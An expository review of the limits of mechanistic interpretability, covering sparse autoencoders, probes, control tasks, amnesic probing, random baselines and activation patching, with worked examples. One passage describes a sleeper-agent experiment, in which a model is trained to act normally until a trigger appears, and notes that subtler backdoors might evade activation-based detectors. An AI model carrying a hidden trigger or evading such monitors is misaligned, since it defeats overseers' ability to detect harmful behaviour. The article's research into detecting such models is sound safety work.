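# Limits of mechanistic interpretability: causal claims, partial explanations and the search for a complete feature basis

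## What does mechanistic interpretability set out to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying its internal parts and showing how they turn an input into an output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's parameters, or weights) until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand it. Testing a network from the outside is not enough, because two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently, and one may use a method that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding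 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as one of the main reasons to study a network's internals.

The field's founding comparison is with reverse engineering software. A programmer who has only a compiled program, the binary, can sometimes work back to readable source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped to do the same for neural networks in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". One of them, Chris Olah, spelled out the parallels in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022): parameters correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor, the network's internal state to memory, and a neuron or a direction to a variable. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah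 added that ordinary software is written as source code before it becomes a binary, while training goes straight from an objective to parameters. In this comparison, interpretability would produce the missing source code after training.

Olah also uses the comparison with software to argue for a method. Nobody could list what a network does on every possible input, since the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Reverse engineers of software avoid the same problem by studying code, which is a finite description of the program's behaviour on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but researchers can interpret a weight only if they know what it connects, just as they can interpret an instruction like y = x + 5 only if they know what x and y stand for. Olah concludes that researchers must break a network's internal state into pieces that they can understand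 independently. Much of the dispute about the field's limits is over whether such pieces exist and how anyone would recognise them.

In its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps as pseudocode, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). But Barez and colleagues list complete understanding as only one of six research orientations, and some researchers now prefer to build monitoring and control tools that don't require it.

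### One token's path through a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. For example, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it predicts the token that follows the last one, "in".

The network first looks up a vector for "in", the token's embedding. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at that position which each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part. Writing h for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, one layer computes

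h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. Attention is where information crosses from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. A head computes a weight for the present position and every earlier one, collects a transformed copy of the residual stream at each in proportion to these weights, and adds the total to the stream at the present position. One head might in this way bring information about "Tower" to the position of "in".

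The MLP treats each position separately and consists of neurons. Neuron i takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h′ + cᵢ)

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds aᵢ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Researchers also use "activation" for any number or vector, including the residual stream, that the network computes while processing an input.

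After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, with "Paris" the highest if the model predicts correctly. Components only add to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) therefore presents the prediction as a sum of component outputs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the path that bypasses every layer often supplies simple statistics about token pairs, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

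A researcher can use the sum to see how much each component added to the score for "Paris", but it does not make the stream readable. A residual stream has from a few hundred to tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as that. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons have contributed to the stream than it has dimensions. The stream also has no natural axes, since rotating it along with all the matrices that touch it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look at directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates, and measure how far an activation extends along one. Inside the MLP, however, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to represent something.

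### From neurons to learned dictionaries

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looked for algorithms in the connections between neurons. The journal Distill, which published the essay, summarised its case as three claims: networks contain meaningful features, these features connect to form meaningful circuits, and both recur across networks.

A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a car. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to find. If features must be properties that people can name, the definition excludes any property people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, which assumes that such units exist. Barez and colleagues require a feature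 to have a causal influence on behaviour, while others use the term for any direction or subspace.

Neurons proved hard to use as units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

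The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Many directions can be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so features seldom interfere if only a few are present at once. Earlier experiments by the same group showed that small networks learn to do this when the useful features are rare in the data. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token correctly but must guess among three tokens in the other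 cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

If features do lie along overlapping directions, one can try to learn those directions from data. This is what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. It is a small separate network that rebuilds an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ from a learned dictionary:

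x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The weights fᵢ(x) are the activations of the autoencoder's own units, its latents, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

averaged over a large body of text. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the trade between the two. Counting the active latents would be the more obvious penalty, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training could not use it. The directions must also keep a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest latents.

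Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. They call the learned units features, but "latent" is more careful, because a unit that helps rebuild activations may not match anything the network uses. The objective above contains no term for the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use effects on the output as a separate check.

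A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder learns to reconstruct an activation. Both use only a few active latents at a time. With transcoders, researchers could build circuits out of learned units. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out one behaviour. In a well-known example, a pair of attention heads finds an earlier occurrence of the present token and copies what followed it, so that after one mention of "Harriet Vane" a second "Harriet" raises the logit of "Vane". *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method that replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder spanning several layers, then graphs how latents influence one another and the output for a given prompt. Some research has moved back towards neurons, and Barez and colleagues cite recent work that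 finds interpretable structure in the MLP's own hidden layer.

### Causal effects and mechanisms

Researchers test claims about these parts with a few standard tools. A probe is a classifier, often linear, trained to predict a chosen property from activations, such as whether a review is favourable. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, they might save the layer-5 activations from "The Colosseum is in", insert them into the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome".

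These tools are used to answer different kinds of question, which are usually sorted using three levels proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums up the levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns association, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs. Doing concerns intervention, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. For example, a low barometer reading is associated with rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a past case if x had been different.

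*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to a model's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that is an association, and something in an earlier layer could be driving both. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the experiment has shown an effect of intervention for the prompts tested. An example of a counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying.

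Pearl's method for counterfactuals is to infer the background circumstances from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that this requires a fully specified causal model, and Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second of these steps. Their argument is open to dispute, because a neural network is closer to a fully specified model than almost anything else in science. Given the weights, and with random sampling switched off, anyone can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and read off the exact result. This answers counterfactual questions about activations but helps less with questions about concepts. To find out what the model would have answered if it had believed the Eiffel Tower was in Italy, somebody must first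 decide which activations make up that belief and which should stay as they were.

A component can affect a model's output without being the mechanism that produces it. Removing a radio's fuse stops the sound, which shows that the fuse matters but not how a radio turns waves into speech. Likewise, if patching one attention head changes which name a model puts at the end of a sentence, then the head affects the answer on those prompts. Joshi and colleagues deny that this makes it *the* mechanism, since other routes through the network may serve the same function. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fuller explanation, of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out that it used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, in effect treating numbers as rotations and combining the angles. Their account describes what the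 model's parts represent and what operations they perform on those representations. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanism" for that kind of organisation, and regard evidence that an intervention changes behaviour as support for a much weaker claim.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, which is plausible because some of those verbs may be mere convention.

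### What a complete and unique list of features would be

A dictionary of features for one layer is complete if its latents account for everything in the layer's activations that affects what the network does. Bricken and colleagues require only that their features explain a significant portion of the layer's function.

The list of features is unique if any other list that meets the same requirements differs only in the order and scale of its entries. Accurate reconstruction alone does not guarantee this. Joshi and colleagues point out that you can mix any autoencoder's latents by an invertible transformation and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. For example, a latent for speech and a latent for music can become two blends of speech and music. A sparsity penalty raises the loss for many such blends, but different sparse dictionaries can still score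 about equally well.

Researchers often call a learned dictionary a "feature basis", and Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete linear basis". In linear algebra, an overcomplete basis is a contradiction, because a basis for a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 directions and each vector has exactly one set of weights over them. With 4,096 directions, exact reconstruction leaves at least 3,584 dimensions of freedom in the weights, before sparsity and the ban on negative values narrow the choice. For example, suppose a dictionary for the plane contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) can then be written as the sum of the two axis directions, each with weight 1, or as √2 times the diagonal. The sparsity penalty is 2 for the first description and about 1.41 for the second, so training will favor the single diagonal latent.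 But the activation is (1, 1) whether the network treats the input as two properties or as one compound property, so the activation alone cannot determine which description matches the network.

Mathematicians, following Jacques Hadamard, call a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Researchers looking for a layer's features have to assume that a solution exists, because nothing guarantees that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Whether the solution is unique depends on what they require of the list of features, or dictionary, besides accurate reconstruction. The solution is stable if training on a slightly different sample of text gives nearly the same dictionary, which uniqueness does not guarantee.

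There are therefore three reasons to doubt the project that Olah compared to reading a compiled program. Its methods may show correlations or isolated causal effects more reliably than mechanisms. Its explanations, whether a circuit for one behaviour or a dictionary for a whole layer, may cover only part of what a network does. And the search for one complete and unique set of features may not be a well-posed problem, in which case researchers would have to say which of several possible descriptions they want and for what purpose.

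## Does finding a concept inside a network show that the network uses it?

Researchers who want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech can run it on sentences that linguists have already tagged, save the activation vector h at each word, and train a probe to predict the tag from h. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

P(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

and training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the predictions match the linguists' tags. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

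High accuracy shows that h contains information about parts of speech, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned the grammar itself, as a powerful enough probe could from the raw text of a sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if h preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

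Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to show how much a probe can do by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help here, so a probe must recognise the word and remember its tag. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

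and tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

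The control is itself flawed, because a probe must read the word's identity from h to learn the random tags. Its score on them therefore depends on the representation as well as on its capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting the model learned the random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. It would have been the worst of the probes compared if ranked by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

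Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. It scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

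### Removing what a probe has found

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and watched what happened to the model's predictions. They trained a linear probe, took its direction w, and deleted that component from every activation:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

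They then trained another probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The experiment used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. With no words masked, BERT's final layer predicted 94.1% of them correctly. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut this to 61.9%, while deleting random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so BERT appeared to rely on that information. A probe could also detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting that information left BERT's accuracy slightly higher than before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced BERT's accuracy. Six is a small sample, and when the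 words were masked, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, against 0.3 for random directions. Still, the experiment showed that a probe can easily detect a property that matters little or not at all to the prediction.

Amnesic probing depends on removing the right information and nothing else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the iterative method often removed far too much. The method needed 779 deletions in a 768-dimensional space to erase dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions lowered it to 4.7%, so the fall was no evidence that BERT used the labels. The researchers then tried deleting one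 direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. This took 41 deletions and left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletions. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a concept, left accuracy at 86.8%. BERT therefore seems to use information tied to dependency labels, but the apparent effect shrinks from 85 points with the iterative method to 15 with the second method and 7 with LEACE.

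*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) identifies a problem that gentler erasers do not solve. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for gender and one for profession, the two are correlated in the data, and the model predicts profession from the profession coordinate alone. Even if the gender coordinate separates men from women perfectly, a probe for gender may also put weight on profession. Training favours the widest gap between the classes, and Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe will use the profession coordinate whenever this helps to separate the cases closest to the boundary. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the profession coordinate, the model's accuracy drops, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model was using gender. The proof concerns trained probes, but directions computed as the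 difference between class averages have a similar weakness, because the average man and the average woman in such data also differ in profession. An experimenter can also wrongly conclude that a network does not use a concept, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, accuracy can hold up after a deletion when the network has the same information elsewhere.

### The inputs that excite a unit most

With a probe, researchers start from a concept and look for it in the activations. They can also start from a unit, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and ask what those inputs have in common. Most neurons and latents get their labels this way.

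Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label a researcher gives a neuron can depend on which texts they search. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream at BERT's final layer, not an MLP unit. The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly would have supported a confident label within any one of three sources, but the pattern differed between sources. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of coats and briefcases.

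The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, so finding a pattern did not show that a neuron was special. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike because BERT places sentences with similar meanings near one another. They suggest that the patterns vary between datasets because BERT places each dataset in its own region, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each. Some directions did track a word's frequency consistently in more than one dataset, and the researchers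 advised checking any interpretation on several datasets.

Dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents are too large for people to label, so language models now do much of this work. One model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to make predictions that researchers can score. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score reflects how well the predictions correlate with the real values. In detection scoring, it identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, and researchers can report either score as an AUROC.

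A description based on the examples that activate a latent may fit those examples well but miss what the latent fails to detect. A latent described as detecting harmful requests, for example, might respond to only some of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without using descriptions, since a bad description could make a good latent look unreliable. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and defined sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activated the latent.

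The researchers tried this on a dictionary of about a million latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poorly matched passages do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The 82 latents were therefore unreliable detectors of what they appeared to represent. But the researchers had already excluded 79% of their sample, mostly latents that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples, and they warn that this may favour simpler latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew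 wider.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If an interpretability score measures what a network has learned, it should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

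- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept.

As a control that should fail, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens. The autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test descriptions of them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. They also measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

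In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar, and on the reconstruction measures the random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control. In the smallest model, the random versions had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap with the trained model narrowed as models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the dictionary. In a 1-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time reconstructed activations much worse, yet their latents scored about as well.

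Random layers can produce interpretable latents because they do not erase the identity of the words. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz with few nonzero entries in z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of different directions with the same sparse coefficients z. Nonlinear layers complicate this, although random ones preserved or even increased sparse structure in toy experiments. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether this structure comes mainly from the text or from the network.

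One of their examples shows a problem that the scores don't capture. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a latent fired on the word "trainers", and its automated description began with "nouns denoting people who train others". But one of the latent's strongest examples was an advertisement for Asics running shoes, so it had learned to recognise the word rather than the concept in the description.

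Heap and colleagues found one measure that still separated trained networks from random ones. For each latent, they calculated what share pₜ of its total activation, in its strongest examples, fell on each distinct token t, and took the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more. In random networks entropy tended to stay low, and the latents whose activation did spread out were harder to describe. In trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents fired on many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. The researchers call this a rough proxy for abstractness. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, only that a high average score is no proof that they have.

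In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. Using a trained Gemma 2 2B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines, whose latents had frozen random directions, frozen random input weights, or directions that had to stay close to a random start. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying given concepts with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing specific facts.

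These results are less damaging than they look, because every baseline left part of the autoencoder free to learn. "Close" here meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts nearly perpendicular to any given target, but it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with the target while keeping 0.8 with its start. The experiment still shows that the usual scores change little when what the autoencoder can learn is severely restricted.

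### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse form of the same problem. In its demonstration, a BERT with random weights processes 300 film reviews. Some components of its activations correlate with whether a review is favourable, and a probe predicts this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these weak correlations, but it would not remove effects that are much stronger than guessing yet typical of a random network.

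The paper's remedy is to make random networks the baseline. Researchers compute some score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the real BERT easily beat guessing, but at no layer was their accuracy distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies. On part-of-speech tagging, it was distinguishable only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing therefore credits the network with structure that was already in its input.

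The test can also confirm an effect but show that it is smaller than it seemed. Earlier researchers used probes to argue that language models contain a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names already explains about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers on top of these embeddings lowers the figure to about 38%, and the trained layers score clearly above that baseline. The model learns some geography in its layers, but much of the information a probe finds comes from the embeddings.

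The broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions q about the network C they want answered and how much weight each has (a distribution μ), which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error (D). The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest expected error,

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ

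where q(C) is the network's true answer to a question and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts. For an ordinary probe, the only question is which label goes with an activation. The probe's score therefore gives no information about what would happen if somebody changed the activation. The paper asks researchers to report uncertainty and the baselines they ruled out, and to report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. It concedes that beating a random network is a low bar and exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

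### When correlation is enough

Joshi and colleagues address the same gap between measurement and claim by matching common methods to the level of evidence they supply. An automated description that predicts when a latent will fire on new text is evidence of association. Researchers often go further and conclude that the latent *is* the concept in the description. That claim about meaning would be false of the "trainers" latent, which recognised only a word. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which a linear probe reads a property accurately, but pushing activations along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. The probe's accuracy shows that the property is decodable, but does not establish that researchers can use the direction to control the model.

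For some purposes, though, being able to decode a concept is enough. Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors, citing an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The detector used the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of short dialogues, for example ones where it answered yes and ones where it answered no when asked if it was doing something dangerous. These dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

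MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to a gap between triggered and normal activations so wide that many directions would have separated them. The result is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents danger. A monitor can still work if the correlation holds in the cases where it is used, but a subtler backdoor might leave no such gap. Barez and colleagues therefore advise against judging a model's safety from probes alone. They see probes as most useful for generating hypotheses, as a way to decide with little compute which directions and layers are worth testing by intervention.

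## Does changing a network's activations reveal its mechanism?

An intervention can show that an activation affects the output, which a probe cannot, because any difference in the output must come from the activation researchers changed. But a causal effect alone does not reveal the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those descriptions. Interventions belong to the last step. How well they test a description depends on the value researchers insert and on how the rest of the network responds.

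### Patching and ablation

Mueller (2024) explains activation patching in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are". Suppose researchers want to know whether a certain attention head carries the subject's number. They run the model on "The managers" and save the head's output. Then they run it on "The manager" and record the logit difference

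D = logit("is") − logit("are")

Finally, they rerun "The manager" with the saved output in place of the head's own, let the later layers recompute, and record the new difference D′. The patch has removed a fraction 1 − D′/D of the model's preference for "is". If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the fraction is two thirds. A fraction above 1 means the model now favours "are".

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. The head might also encode that the subject is a person, but patching between the prompts would not reveal this because the subject is a person in both.

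In an ablation, researchers have no matched prompt to supply the replacement value, so they must choose one another way. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 over ordinary text and is 6 on the prompt of interest. Zero ablation lowers it by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resample ablation, which takes the value from another prompt, lowers it by 2 if that value is 4. Zero ablation therefore measures the effect of the unit's whole contribution, including a constant part that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the part specific to this prompt. Resample ablation replaces the specific part with that of another prompt, which may push the output towards a different answer.

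Mueller regards zero ablation as unprincipled except for units that are normally zero, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The mean can also be a value that never occurs naturally. If the joint activations of two neurons form a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces. Resampled values do occur naturally, but the results are noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with replacements drawn from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them.

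### An effect through a disconnected unit

Since a feature may lie along a direction that runs across many neurons, researchers also patch single directions. For a direction v of length 1, they change the activation h to

h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

which gives h the source run's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can produce exactly the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use.

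A toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

We can patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source activation (5, 0, 5) has the value 5/√2 along v, and the target (1, 0, 1) has the value 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0). The patched units are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the network's stored value of x. But the third unit still holds 1. The output changes because the difference in the first unit, which varies with x but affects nothing, makes the patch change the second unit, which affects the output but normally never varies. Copying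 the first two units in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the larger patch has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

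Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for a direction that carries the name's position. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output in a chosen way. They searched in the layer-8 MLP's hidden neurons and in the residual stream just after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also repeated each patch after deleting part of the direction. In the MLP, they deleted the part that its output matrix maps to zero, which has no route to the model's output. The residual stream has no such part, so they deleted the part that does not affect where the three main name-copying heads attend.

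| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network, and it fails two checks. It loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence anything is removed. Patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

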